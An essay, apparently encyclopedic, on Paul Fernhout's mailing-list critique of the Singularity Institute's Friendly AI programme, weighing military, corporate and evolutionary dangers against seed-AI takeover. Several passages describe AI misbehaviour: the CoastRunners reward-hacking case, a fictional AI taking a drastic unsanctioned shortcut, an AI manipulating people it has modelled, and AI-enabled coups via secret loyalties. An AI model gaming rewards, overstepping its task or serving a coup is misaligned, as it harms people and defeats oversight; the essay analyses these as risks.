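# Paul D. Fernhout's criticism of the Singularity Institute's approach to Friendly AI

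## Friendly AI, the mailing lists and Fernhout's posts

Paul D. Fernhout is a software developer who has argued on public mailing lists since 2000 that the largest danger from advanced machines comes from the people, armies and competing companies that decide what the machines are for. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit founded in 2000 around the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky and later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the danger came from the goals that programmers give to the first machine able to improve itself. Fernhout therefore wanted society to change before such machines arrive, while the Institute wanted researchers to solve a design problem by then.

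Both took seriously the prospect of a Singularity, a predicted period when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. They disagreed about what anyone could usefully do beforehand.

### What the Institute proposed

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The word "Friendly" describes outward behaviour, and Yudkowsky did not mean that engineers should copy human friendship instincts into a machine. He ruled out safeguards that depend on the AI being dim or misinformed, because they might work for a while, then fail completely as the AI grew cleverer. He also wrote that designers should assume they cannot hold an AI by force.

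The urgency came from the idea of a seed AI, an AI able to improve its own design repeatedly. Each improvement makes the machine a better designer, which makes the next improvement easier. The machine can also add hardware, and its transistors switch far faster than neurons fire. Yudkowsky thought the most likely outcome was that a single seed AI would very rapidly become superintelligent, and he advised designers to plan for this to take weeks or hours. Such a machine would soon master nanotechnology, building things at the molecular scale, and would then hold, at least potentially, "nearly absolute physical power over our world". After that, nobody could count on being able to shut it down. Yudkowsky therefore required that the first version to pass the human level contain no unrecoverable error, a requirement he labelled "Get it right the first time".

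Yudkowsky considered programmer error nearly certain, so he divided the work into three problems. Content is getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, acquisition is getting it to learn what Friendliness involves, and structure is getting it to want to learn. He thought only the structural problem was unique to Friendly AI. If the structure was sound, the AI would help correct its makers' mistakes about content. For the content, he assumed a model based on volition, in which the AI should avoid causing involuntary pain, death or alteration, try to do something about them where it finds them, and try to fulfil the requests of sentient beings.

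Yudkowsky defended planning for the extreme case by comparing it to bridge-building. A cautious forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer plans for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. A few million lives would depend on an AI that controls traffic and billions on an AI with advanced nanotechnology, so by his rough calculation a 0.1% chance of the second deserves as much weight as the certainty of the first. He disowned the strict arithmetic but kept the principle that stakes should count alongside probabilities. That principle does not by itself favour the Institute's problem over Fernhout's, since a war fought with self-replicating weapons would also put billions of lives at risk.

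Yudkowsky's approach largely leaves out society by assumption. He told designers not to rely on an AI having to cooperate with humans within the world economy and the existing balance of power, because an AI with its own nanotechnology might not need anyone's cooperation. He also held that humans evolved a tendency to abuse power, and that an AI need not have it. Even if both points are right, they leave open who would build the AI, with whose money and for what purpose, and Fernhout's criticism starts with those questions. Among policy options, Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with a minus sign and "selective support" with a plus.

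Yudkowsky and Fernhout had closer views on evolving populations of AIs than this suggests. Yudkowsky thought that breeding diverse populations of AIs, which would interact and evolve, would make Friendliness substantially harder to achieve. Fernhout's later warnings about predatory software also begin with such populations.

The Institute took on the design problem itself partly because its researchers expected AI's benefits and competitive advantages to make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce. In *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, a recruiting notice for summer 2010, the Institute described shaping the Singularity as "the world's most important task" and equated this with averting human extinction. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling AI friendliness on its own and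 that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was "just go do it".

Yudkowsky also wrote, in a note in *The Plan to Singularity* on events since July 2000, that the Institute did not currently plan to use an open-source method and that a private research team would design the seed AI. Fernhout publishes his software under free licences and wants the technology leading up to a Singularity developed in the open, so he disagreed with the Institute about method as well as priorities. Nobody uses the term "Friendly AI" any more, according to a September 2022 notice at the top of *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (2007).

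### SL4 and the Extropians

Much of the early argument over these ideas took place on mailing lists. The Extropians list, the older of the two most important, served a branch of transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. In its early years members paid to join and could not copy messages to outsiders, and nobody archived the earliest messages, which horrified Yudkowsky (1999), in *Nextropians*. In September 1998 members debated at length the Singularity as described by Vernor Vinge, the writer who popularised the term. A year later Yudkowsky (1999), in *Singularity?*, sketched for them how one might begin, with a planetary computer network, some open-source seed AI code and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory. It would all be over "before anyone has time to panic". The list's later form, extropy-chat or ExI Chat, was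 still in use in November 2025, when Clark (2025) sent it a collection of forecasts in *When will the singularity happen?*.

The Extropians had a reputation for free-market politics. In his hostile portrait *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described them as wanting to push every technology ahead as fast as possible and get rid of governments along the way. Fernhout has complained more mildly that many transhumanists embrace radical technical change while holding largely unexamined beliefs about competition and markets.

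SL4, short for "shock level four", dealt more narrowly with the Singularity and its consequences. It was running by April 2000, when Greg A (2000) suggested in *washington post article* that the growth of automation be restrained so that it would not "dilute our essential humanity". In the October 2004 thread *The Future of Human Evolution*, one participant dismissed legal systems as a red herring, arguing that after a Singularity they would either not exist or be changed beyond recognition.

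On SL4, the complaint closest to Fernhout's came from Bill Hibbard, who wanted governments to permit AI but regulate it. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, argued that the Institute had made a fundamental error by failing to recognise the importance of the political process in creating safe AI. Yudkowsky (2003) replied within hours, and a long discussion followed. Hibbard reports in *SIAI critique* that Goertzel suggested much of the disagreement was about how quickly the Singularity would develop. That explanation also fits Fernhout's case. If a seed AI goes from laboratory project to world power in a week, legislatures and welfare systems have no time to respond, and can influence it only beforehand, through the people who build it. If the change takes decades, institutions can shape it throughout.

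### Fernhout's work before the posts

Fernhout came to these questions from robotics and biology. He studied psychology under George Miller at Princeton, and his undergraduate work on semantic networks (maps of how concepts relate) was one of several inspirations for WordNet, a database of English word meanings. In 1986 he spent nine months visiting Hans Moravec's Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, while Moravec was writing *Mind Children*, a book about machines as humanity's successors. He also managed a robotics laboratory at Princeton. In 1988 he gave up robotics and artificial-life research after presenting a simulation of vicious self-replicating robots. He then entered the graduate programme in ecology and evolution at the State University of New York at Stony Brook. He wanted to learn more so that he could simulate gardens and space habitats, as he explained in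 *A letter from Gaia to humanity on the joy of expectation* (Fernhout, 2008). With Cynthia Kurtz he has since written free software, including a garden simulator and Rakontu, a program that helps small groups share stories and make sense of them.

*Will Mind Children Make People Obsolete?* (Fernhout, 2008) contains an essay he wrote around 1992, during his Stony Brook years, that shows how that training set him apart from the Institute. He wrote it in response to a researcher at Moravec's laboratory who had told him that intelligent robots would replace humans in about fifty years, and that this was good. Fernhout replied with the example of the hydra, a freshwater animal about five millimetres long that has no brain and has flourished for tens of millions of years. A large brain might even be a handicap to it. He argued that survival depends on fit with an environment, and that intelligence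 is only one way of achieving it. He expected intelligent machines to evolve into many designs with many goals. Some would exterminate people, some would keep them as pets, and others would defend their right to live freely. In his worst case, humans would live in the gaps of a machine civilisation, much as cockroaches live in cities.

The hydra example is weaker than Fernhout suggested. He allowed for one exception, a total reworking of the earth's waters, and the Institute feared something on that scale. Yudkowsky discusses the sceptic's example of an AI that turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware to settle a mathematical conjecture, which no hydra would survive. Fernhout also granted that humans and intelligent machines might compete for the same niche far more than machines and hydra would. These objections don't undermine his expectation of many competing lineages, where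 Yudkowsky pictured one dominant machine.

Bryan Bishop, a transhumanist programmer who took part in several of these discussions, called the essay "pretty weak" but said Fernhout was not wrong. He thought the Extropians had been discussing the same ideas for decades. Fernhout conceded that the essay had considered only unaugmented humans and stand-alone machines, and nothing in between. He still maintained that the transhumanist writing he had seen, which he admitted was not much, lacked a basic understanding of ecology and evolution. In 2008 he expected people to face these problems within fifty years, or even twenty, whereas in 1992 he had suggested 5,000 to 500,000 years.

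### The posts in order

The texts quoted here come from the mailing lists unrev-II, OpenVirgle, Open Manufacturing and p2p-research. None come from SL4 or extropy-chat. Unrev-II grew out of a colloquium held by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart. His Bootstrap Institute aimed to help groups get better at solving problems, including the problem of how to improve further. The other three lists drew people interested in open-source space settlement, open designs for physical goods, and cooperative production.

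- 20 January 2000, unrev-II: Fernhout (2000), in *"S" curve limitations related to bootstrapping and evolution*, compared bootstrapping, in which each improvement feeds the next, to a nuclear explosion.
- 18 December 2000, unrev-II: Fernhout (2000), in *Is "bootstrapping" part of the problem?*, asked "bootstrapping towards what end?" and urged Engelbart's circle to adopt a statement of human value.
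- 8 October 2008, OpenVirgle: Fernhout posted the 1992 essay, and the next day he mentioned that he had just signed up for the extropian chat list and might post there someday.
- 28 June 2009, Open Manufacturing: Fernhout (2009), in *Marshall Brain's Robotic Nation & comments*, praised a writer on automation and unemployment for bringing ethics into the subject, and called the Singularity a mirror of the people approaching it.
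- 13 and 14 August 2009, Open Manufacturing: after Bishop (2009), in *OK let's upload*, discussed recording a brain in enough detail to run it later as software, Fernhout warned that "digital piranha" would devour such uploads, and he quoted his earlier letters to the inventor Ray Kurzweil.
- 28 September 2009, p2p-research: Fernhout (2009), in *10 Reasons*, answered a warning about seed AI by the blogger Michael Anissimov, which another subscriber had forwarded to the list.
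- 8 December 2009, p2p-research: Fernhout (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, argued that machines merely close to human ability would be enough to end an economy in which most people live by selling their labour.
- 7 June 2010, Open Manufacturing: Fernhout (2010), in *My hypothetical H+ Summit presentation*, outlined in six slides a talk for a transhumanist conference at Harvard, built around the irony of people using tools of abundance with a scarcity mindset.

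None of these posts names the Singularity Institute. Fernhout usually criticized Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* he had read closely, or transhumanists as a group. He comes closest to addressing the Institute's reasoning when he replies to Anissimov's statement that everyone would perish if "we" failed to program the first recursively self-improving seed AI appropriately. Yudkowsky had taken very nearly the same position in 2001.

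Fernhout's view of self-improvement was less settled than his view of society. In December 2000 he called the general bootstrapping of technology "runaway and unstoppable" and quoted Kurzweil's exponential forecasts with approval. Nine years later he wrote that the idea of an AI bootstrapping itself to superhuman ability "can be questioned". These remarks are compatible, since technology as a whole might accelerate without any single machine getting far ahead of the rest. But the later doubt directly affects the Institute's case, which depends on one machine getting so far ahead that nobody can correct it. Fernhout's argument about jobs is less affected because it only requires machines good enough to replace most workers.

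## Machines built to harm on purpose

Fernhout accepts that advanced machines might hurt people without anyone wanting it. An unsigned profile of him on the website The World Transformed describes this as one reason he left robotics. It adds that he gradually came to see a much bigger issue in how people choose what to create. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Machines may harm people by accident, whatever their makers wanted.
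2. Machines are much likelier to harm us if someone designs or trains them to harm other people, for military or commercial reasons.
3. Armies and companies pay for machines of that kind.
4. The choice of what machines are for is therefore a bigger danger than machines slipping out of control.

The profile supports the second step with a comparison to dog breeding. A dog may bite its breeder by accident, but a breeder who raises dogs to bite strangers should expect far more bites at home. The comparison holds only if aggression toward the intended victim also makes aggression toward the owner more likely. In dogs it plausibly does, because aggression is partly a general temperament and dogs often misjudge whom to bite. A guided missile has no temperament, and its purpose doesn't make it more likely to hit its own crew. A machine that picks its own targets and makes its own plans is more like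 the dog, and both Fernhout and the Institute worried about machines of that sort.

The conclusion also depends on the deliberate harms being large, since a likely but limited harm may matter less than an unlikely extinction. In *against "AI risk"*, a 2012 discussion on LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, the original poster asked why the Institute paid so much more attention to runaway AI than to dangers such as highly destructive war. Carl Shulman, who regularly wrote there about catastrophic risks, replied that it is hard to destroy all life with a war that does not involve AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology. Experts on nuclear winter had told him that even a global nuclear war would be very unlikely to cause extinction. He had also considered robotic weapons, including huge numbers of them hunting down the survivors of a war, and did not think that risk was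 very large.

Shulman's reply is a good answer about ordinary wars and drones, but a weaker answer to Fernhout, because Fernhout worried about machines that copy themselves and Shulman had set aside wars fought with AI.

There is good evidence that armies pay for such machines. Around 1992 Fernhout pointed out that the US defence department had been a major funder of robotics and AI, especially Moravec's work. He thought this made it more likely that machines would exterminate humanity and then quickly die out themselves, an outcome that particularly worried him. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Robots Ethics War* (2010) puts the US research and development budget for 2010 at about $143 billion, of which some 60% (roughly $86 billion) went to national defence and 20% (roughly $29 billion) to health.

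Fernhout also objects to this spending because, according to the profile, resources that go into robots that bite cannot go into robots that care for children, herd sheep or bring people food. This objection would apply even if no weapon ever turned on its owner. The budget figures overstate the loss somewhat, because defence research covers much more than weapons. Moravec's laboratory, for example, used military money to study mobile robots, which could be as useful in a hospital as on a battlefield.

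The case against companies is weaker. In *Who's Afraid of the SI?* ("SI" stands for superintelligence), posted to the Extropians list, Moss (1998) asked how many corporations had built nuclear weapons during the arms race, and guessed that companies would use AI only for sales and marketing. Moss also doubted that the military was looking into AI as a weapon in itself, though he was sure it would use AI to control existing weapons and plan strategy. Fernhout's phrase "competitive commercial reasons" has to cover harms much less direct than biting, such as driving rivals out of business or workers out of jobs. Those harms may be serious, but the dog comparison does little to show that they are.

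### The 1988 simulation

Fernhout's personal evidence about military purposes comes from a talk he gave before he left robotics. In the 1980s, on a workstation at North Carolina State University, he wrote a simulation of robots that could repair and copy themselves. They were not very intelligent but were vicious, and the profile calls them cannibalistic. He presented the work at an AI conference in 1988 and told the audience that vicious robots had been easy to build and that cooperative ones would take far more work. Afterwards an official literally patted him on the back and told him to keep up the good work.

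In his essay from around 1992, Fernhout says the official came from the Army, a co-sponsor of the workshop, but in the later profile he says the official came from DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The difference hardly affects the story, since both fund military technology.

Fernhout first took the official's remark as short-sighted encouragement of killing machines, and he stopped working on the code. A few years later he began to wonder whether the official had been encouraging the cooperative robots he had suggested on his last slide. The profile says he has never been quite sure how to interpret the comment. The episode explains why he changed direction, but it is weak evidence of what the military wanted.

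The technical result is more useful, and it supports the Institute's position at least as much as Fernhout's. If vicious machines are easy to make and cooperative ones hard, a programmer with excellent motives can still end up with a vicious one. Fernhout may have done so himself, since the profile says he created his cannibalistic robots accidentally, and a kinder sponsor would not have prevented that. But cooperative machines would also need more money and effort than vicious ones, and Fernhout complains that they get less. One simulation of simple robots is not enough to establish how either point applies to intelligent machines.

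By the time he wrote the essay, Fernhout was considering a return to artificial-life research. He wanted to develop intelligent, self-replicating space habitats that would protect human and other life, and he thought developing such machines directly might cause less suffering than letting them arise on their own. The Institute gave much the same reason for working on Friendly AI.

### Military robots and irony

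Fernhout developed his objection to military robots in an essay about drones, which the profile summarises. He argued that the United States was using public money to build and operate robots that blow up people and things, out of fear about limited oil supplies and related concerns. It could have spent similar sums on robots that help people and build things like solar-thermal power plants, out of confidence that there could be enough energy for everyone. Ironically, a country able to build the drones could also have built enough energy capacity to end the shortage it was fighting over.

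Fernhout has applied this point to more than drones. In his signature line on *Langdon Winner's homepage essay on cyberlibertarianism*, a post about a political theorist who has influenced him, he calls irony the biggest challenge of the twenty-first century. In the same post he quotes Winner, who asks whether people wish to foster the practices, relationships and institutions that computer networks affect. Fernhout asks a similar question about robots, and expects the answer to depend on whether people think in terms of scarcity or abundance.

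The argument is persuasive for wars over things that robots could supply, but it fits the war in Ukraine badly. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) cites a 2023 estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month as it pushed back the Russian invasion. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy then set out to produce a million in 2024, while Russia made billion-dollar deals with Iran to build thousands of unmanned weapons at home. Ukraine built its drones to harm people on purpose, and solar plants could not have replaced them.

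A country under attack can have a good reason to want weapons, so a purpose can be harmful without being wrong. Fernhout's general answer is mutual security, seeking safety by making others safe too. That may prevent some wars, but it offers little to a country that has already been invaded.

### Intentions and results

Fernhout and the Institute worried about different combinations of motive and outcome.

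| | The machine does what its makers intended | The machine does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **The makers mean well** | A robot carries food to people who need it | A system with orders to clear some ground bombs a survey team |
| **The makers mean harm** | A drone kills the people its operators chose | A self-copying weapon kills its makers' own side |

Fernhout stresses the danger of people who mean harm and build machines that obey them, while the Institute stressed the danger of well-meaning people whose machines do something they didn't intend. But when Fernhout answered Anissimov in September 2009, he used an example of the kind the Institute stressed.

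Anissimov had written that AI was coming whether people liked it or not, so it might as well be safe. Fernhout replied with a passage from James P. Hogan's 1979 novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. In it, a computer network called Titan is told to move a piece of lunar terrain that is in the way. Its operators expect it to use ordinary earth-moving equipment, but nobody tells it to. Titan links information from several subsystems that should have stayed separate, finds what it takes to be a shortcut, and bombs the site with a mass driver, a machine that hurls material at high speed. It nearly kills five people surveying the area, and analysts who later study the records report that it "seemed quite proud of itself".

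Nobody in this story wants to hurt anyone. The task is harmless, and the accident comes from a condition so obvious to the operators that they never stated it. After the passage, Fernhout said that a coming Singularity might reflect human values, and that people should get their "moral house in order first". But the surveyors needed a system that understood what its operators took for granted, or that checked before doing something drastic, and better morals would not have given them one. The Institute wanted researchers to work on problems of that sort. Fernhout did note that, unlike in the novel, there may be more than one AI and people may be more closely involved in the system, but neither difference would stop a machine from taking a dangerous shortcut.

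Something similar has happened outside fiction, on a much smaller scale. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at the AI company OpenAI, described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish races, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the training rewarded points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average the program scored higher than human players.

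Here too the makers meant well and left out a condition that seemed obvious to them. Only a game score was at stake, so the case shows how such mistakes arise, but not how much damage they could do in a more capable machine.

### When the machine obeys

In August 1998, members of the Extropians list were arguing about the danger Fernhout stresses, ten years before he joined it. One member, den Otter, was less afraid of servant AIs turning mean than of "ruthless *people*" making themselves superintelligent. Den Otter thought that if governments, big corporations, criminal organisations and the very rich kept the technology to themselves for long enough, everyone else would be finished. Moss replied that even a large American lead in military AI would probably leave time for things to even out, and that nanotechnology would not advance fast enough to produce one dominant power. Their disagreement,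 like Hibbard's with Yudkowsky, depended largely on how fast the technology would advance.

Participants in the 2012 LessWrong discussion made a similar point. One argued that a superintelligent AI with a will of its own could study a person's writings, build a model of that person, and work out how to talk them into serving its goals, but then acknowledged that a human with superintelligent tools could do the same, so the risk was not specific to machines with a will. That concession supports Fernhout's claim that it matters who has the tools and what they want. It does not show that their motives matter more than the machine's, because a human or an AI could carry out the same manipulation.

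A year later, *Near-Term Risk*, a 2013 post on the same forum, warned that killer robots threatened freedom and democracy. Its author had searched LessWrong for terms such as "checks and balances" and found no sign that the group had ever discussed the issue. Fernhout complained of the same gap, a considerable one for a community that had spent years on the danger from AI.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) have since made the case in much more detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. Advanced AI could remove that check by replacing them with systems loyal to a single leader. The leaders of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into systems they supply to an army or a government. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade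 and attack better than anyone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think such a coup could succeed even in an established democracy.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe a possibility, and no such coup has taken place. But their argument fixes a weakness in Fernhout's. He reasoned that machines built to harm others would also harm their makers, so his argument depended on harm spreading beyond its target. In the coup scenarios, the machines never turn on their makers; they do exactly what a few people want, at everyone else's expense. The harm can also be very large and very hard to undo, which answers part of Shulman's objection that war without advanced technology would be unlikely to end humanity.

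Makers who mean harm can also lose control of what they build, as in Fernhout's fear of machines that wipe out humanity and then themselves. In *Killer robots and military ethics*, part of a mailing-list exchange, Sanders (2013) agreed with another member that a device does not necessarily do what its programmer intends. He listed bugs, unforeseen situations, grit in the camera, and "faults" that someone engineers deliberately to be able to deny responsibility. An investigator might then find it hard to tell whether a robot that shot the wrong people had malfunctioned or followed a hidden order.

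A purely technical solution could make Fernhout's problem worse. Learning to make machines do exactly what their makers intend would prevent accidents like Titan's, but it would also give a general or a dictator a more reliable weapon. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was supposed to do more than obey. An AI that avoids causing involuntary death would presumably refuse to carry out a massacre, whoever gave the order. It would protect people from bad intentions as well as accidents, as long as someone chose to build it and nobody else built an obedient one first.

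Recent experience suggests that well-meaning engineers have limited influence over that choice. In 2018 Google employees protested their company's defence work, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over a Pentagon contract. By February 2025, according to Slashdot's *Palantir CEO Calls for Tech Patriotism, Warns of AI Warfare*, Palantir was worth over $292 billion, more than the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and RTX combined. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, was urging Silicon Valley's best engineers to work on national defence because he feared rival countries would make better military use of commercial technology.

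## How competition shapes the machines that get built

In December 2000, when Fernhout asked Engelbart's circle what its bootstrapping was for, he described a danger that does not depend on anyone wanting to do harm. He wrote that many large corporations and bureaucracies already act as machine intelligences, "somewhat like ant colonies", and work towards their own growth. The people inside can do little to redirect them, because each role allows a narrow range of choices and the organisation dismisses anyone who goes more than subtly beyond it. Fernhout took this partly from Langdon Winner's book *Autonomous Technology*.

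Fernhout compared the harm to what happens in a garden, where big plants take light, water and nutrients from small ones simply by growing. A machine intelligence that ran on solar cells might "shade out" humanity in the same way, "bearing it no direct malice". He thought corporations and governments were already shading out the 840 million people who went hungry, by drawing the best minds and assets into ventures that promised a return.

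His American example was welfare reform. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan had just pointed out on television that a five-year limit on benefits would soon take effect. The country had fed every child during the Depression, and now it was cutting programmes for dependent children during its longest economic expansion. Fernhout said that defence contractors and bank bailouts were depriving these children of resources. The example doesn't fit his theory very well. Congress voted for the limit after an open political argument, and no company needed those benefits to grow. Moynihan's own explanation, that children "don't vote, and it shows", blamed politicians.

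Fernhout explained the mechanism better a day or so later, when Rod Welch, who promoted better tools for managing knowledge, asked him to clarify his point. He argued that a company that exists to make a profit needs people only as workers or customers. If a machine can do a job for less, a company that keeps the worker has higher costs than its rivals, so competition forces it to automate regardless of what its managers prefer. Fernhout expected this to happen in small steps that each seemed sensible at the time, and he pointed to the voice-recognition systems that were starting to replace telephone support staff. He thought only governments or the workers themselves could resist. Otherwise, a few owners might end up controlling all the resources while most people had no way to earn a living, much as the enclosure of common land had impoverished the English peasantry.

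This argument is stronger than the one about gardens because it identifies the pressure on each company and explains why good intentions don't relieve it. But it depends on fierce competition, because a monopoly or a family firm content with modest profits can afford to keep its staff.

Fernhout also told Welch that reasons to act come from desires and values, not from intelligence, so giving better tools to organisations that had built 50,000 nuclear warheads would only make them better at what they were already doing. He compared giving them such tools to a small mammal offering to "teach dinosaurs to be better dinosaurs". The Institute came to work on the goals of AI for a similar reason. By 2001 Yudkowsky was not counting on greater intelligence alone to make a machine kind.

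Welch (2000), in *Values and Competence*, replied that people in a society already settle values by arguing, voting, and dividing power so that no person or group holds all of it. If a new power plant threatens a rare fish, the public has to weigh electricity against the fish, and elections are an imperfect but workable way to do that. Competence, like schooling, is neutral and helps people achieve whatever they have chosen. Welch therefore thought Engelbart's project should improve competence and leave values to politics.

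That division of labour is reasonable as long as politics can keep up. But Fernhout expected organisations to adopt the new tools for competitive advantage, and those with the most money could then use them to influence the elections Welch relied on. The two men disagreed less than they seemed to, since government intervention was one of the few remedies Fernhout could see, but he didn't share Welch's trust in the existing political process to provide it.

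### Are companies a good model for AI?

Ten months later, Alex Bokov, who was working on ways to slow ageing, made a similar comparison on the Extropians list without mentioning Fernhout. In *Re: Posthuman Politics* (Bokov, 2001), he called corporations and governments "collective intelligences" and proposed using them as a model system, roughly as a biologist uses mice. He wrote that anyone who found a way to make them friendly would have "something resembling a game plan" for AI.

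Bokov wasn't encouraged by the results so far. He saw collective intelligences as more powerful than the sum of their parts, and indifferent to people's welfare unless markets or laws forced them to care. He thought they had about the emotional maturity of toddlers and were short-sighted even when it harmed them.

He was answering Dan Clemmensen, who wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible to shorten the period in which humans might destroy themselves. Clemmensen considered both Yudkowsky's programming and Bokov's social reform misdirected because he thought no human could analyse a superintelligence well enough to affect its morality. Bokov's proposal avoids part of that difficulty because people can study a company today.

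Bokov expected Yudkowsky to object that organisations behave badly because they inherit aggression from their human designers, and that an AI need not inherit it. Bokov replied that evolution also produced the manners that stop people from hitting a queue-jumper. People who deal with each other repeatedly do better by cooperating, and children need years to learn how. An AI without human instincts would lack the good ones too, and raising an adolescent cleverer than its parents would be "challenging". He added that Yudkowsky was also a product of evolution and might pass his failings on to an AI. These are good reasons to doubt that Friendliness would be easy to build, but they are weaker as an objection to trying, because by then Yudkowsky was proposing to design it deliberately rather than wait for it to appear by itself.

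The LessWrong post *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* reports an objection to comparing organisations with superhuman AI, made by Luke Muehlhauser, who led the Institute in the early 2010s. Muehlhauser reserved the term "superhuman" for something at least as good as people at nearly every skill they use to reach their goals, including social manipulation and composing music. An organisation may be better than most people at digging oil wells, but it isn't better at everything. It also shares the limits of the humans in it, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could fill a warehouse.

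The post's author answered that only the skills relevant to an organisation's goals should count, so an oil company's inability to write a symphony is irrelevant. Organisations also own warehouses full of computers, and many pay for AI research, which gives them a way to improve their own thinking. One commenter objected that organisations suffer severe diminishing returns as they grow, and another replied that they rule the world anyway.

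Much of this dispute depends on the kind of task. According to Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, a corporation is superhuman at work that divides well among many paid people, and otherwise performs no better than a very able human. A thousand clerks can search an archive far faster than one clerk, but a thousand mediocre mathematicians may never find a proof that takes one long, original train of thought. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* applies the philosopher Nick Bostrom's three categories of superintelligence, which are based on speed, quality of thought and the combination of many minds. Corporations come closest to the third, although Bostrom keeps the term for groups much more powerful than any that exist now. Companies are also bad at using what their members know. *The UFAI among us*, another LessWrong post, describes them as good at passing information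 down a hierarchy and poor at passing it up.

A company resembles a seed AI in that it can have aims few of its members would choose for themselves, gather resources, and use them to become more capable. But it can't copy its best engineer a million times or redesign its employees' brains, and even a reorganisation can take months. Corporate history therefore gives little support to the Institute's fear that one system might get far ahead of everyone else within weeks. It is more useful for judging whether a powerful system will keep pursuing a badly chosen goal after people complain about the results, and Bokov and Fernhout had plenty of examples of that.

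In the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation?*, Robert Miles, who makes films about AI safety, points out that people who call corporations misaligned superintelligences tend to split along political lines over what to do about them. Some want corporations controlled much more tightly or abolished.

Another difference, which automation may remove, is that a company needs employees, who can refuse an order, go on strike or tell a newspaper. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar made the same point about the soldiers a coup requires. If companies have to automate to compete, as Fernhout argued, they will gradually lose the people who restrain them and become more like the machine intelligences he said they already were. Obedient AI wouldn't prevent this, because a company could still do things that hardly anyone wanted even if every system in it did exactly what its manager asked.

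### Digital piranha

In his letters to Kurzweil, which Bishop later put on his website, Fernhout applied the argument about competition to software. He thought Kurzweil's hopes for uploading showed too little knowledge of evolutionary biology. An upload would copy a "clunky chemical architecture" and need huge amounts of memory and processing time just to run. Fernhout argued that programs that had evolved inside computers would be small and quick, and in the August 2009 thread he estimated that a trillion of them could fit in the space of one upload. They would overwrite the upload's memory and take its processor time. The upload might adapt to defend itself, but he thought that would seriously disrupt its continuity with the original person.

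Fernhout expected attackers and defenders to evolve together into something more stable eventually, but only after "ages of chaos and suffering", like those he associated with the rise of agricultural states and industrial empires. He thought wealth would not protect anyone who uploaded their mind. The only alternative he could see was to keep the digital world from becoming so competitive, which probably meant making the people who build it less competitive first. He wrote that even one extra second of peaceful running time might decide whether humanity survived, and that people would have to gain that second beforehand by improving the world for others.

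According to Fernhout, Kurzweil's answer was essentially that very capable AIs would protect everyone. Fernhout had little faith in "willing and happy digital slaves" that highly competitive companies would build with secret methods.

Fernhout's evidence that software can evolve predators was Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Tom Ray created around 1990. Ray wrote an eighty-instruction program that only copied itself, and put it in a block of simulated memory. The copies competed for space and processor time, while random errors produced variants. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, starting mostly with the oldest. Ray gave the programs no task to get better at. In the words of an encyclopedia passage that Fernhout quoted, "there is simply survival and death". Parasites soon appeared that were about half as long as the original program. They had lost the instructions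 for copying and used their neighbours' instead.

Tierra showed that parasites can arise without a malicious programmer and that being small can help a program spread. It provides much less support for the idea that small programs would devour a large one. Ray allowed his programs to read and run each other's code but not to write over it, so the parasites never did what Fernhout feared his piranha would do. He also designed a special machine language in which a randomly altered program often still worked, whereas a random change to ordinary software usually breaks it. Tierra contained nothing like an upload with security software, backups and human allies who could disconnect the computer.

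The link between competitive builders and a competitive digital world is also weaker than Fernhout suggested. A greedy company may have excellent security because its customers demand it, and a generous hobbyist may release a dangerous program by mistake. Competition still matters because it gives companies a reason to launch early and spend less on security.

Fernhout also objected to patents and copyrights, which he saw as a way of creating scarcity. Kurzweil had written that business models based on intellectual property need protection to keep the supply of new work from being put at risk. Fernhout replied that in the future Kurzweil predicted, machines would meet everyone's material needs and people would have plenty of time to create things for free. He argued that free software had been held back because programmers had to feed their families. His account is plausible for life after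 abundance arrives, but the danger he described comes earlier, while developers still need to earn a living.

### Replies to the piranha argument

Giulio Prisco, the transhumanist whose question about uploading had prompted Bishop's message, thought Fernhout's points made "a lot of sense". He was less worried because he expected most uploads to add AI subsystems to themselves or merge with them. He didn't think this would break their continuity, since most people go through several radical changes in life and remain themselves. "Another assumption," Fernhout answered. "Maybe right, maybe not." Fernhout's own claim that adapting would break continuity is also an assumption, and neither man offered a test for when an altered upload stops being the same person.

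Ben Lipkowitz, another subscriber, gave a more practical answer, comparing the piranha to bacteria and saying that uploads would need an immune system. If something got through, they could delete everything in memory, restore a backup and use better security next time. He also argued that evolution was too slow to produce intelligent predators any time soon. By 2009 more than a billion computers were on the internet, most of them with very poor security, but people had written all the spam bots, viruses and worms.

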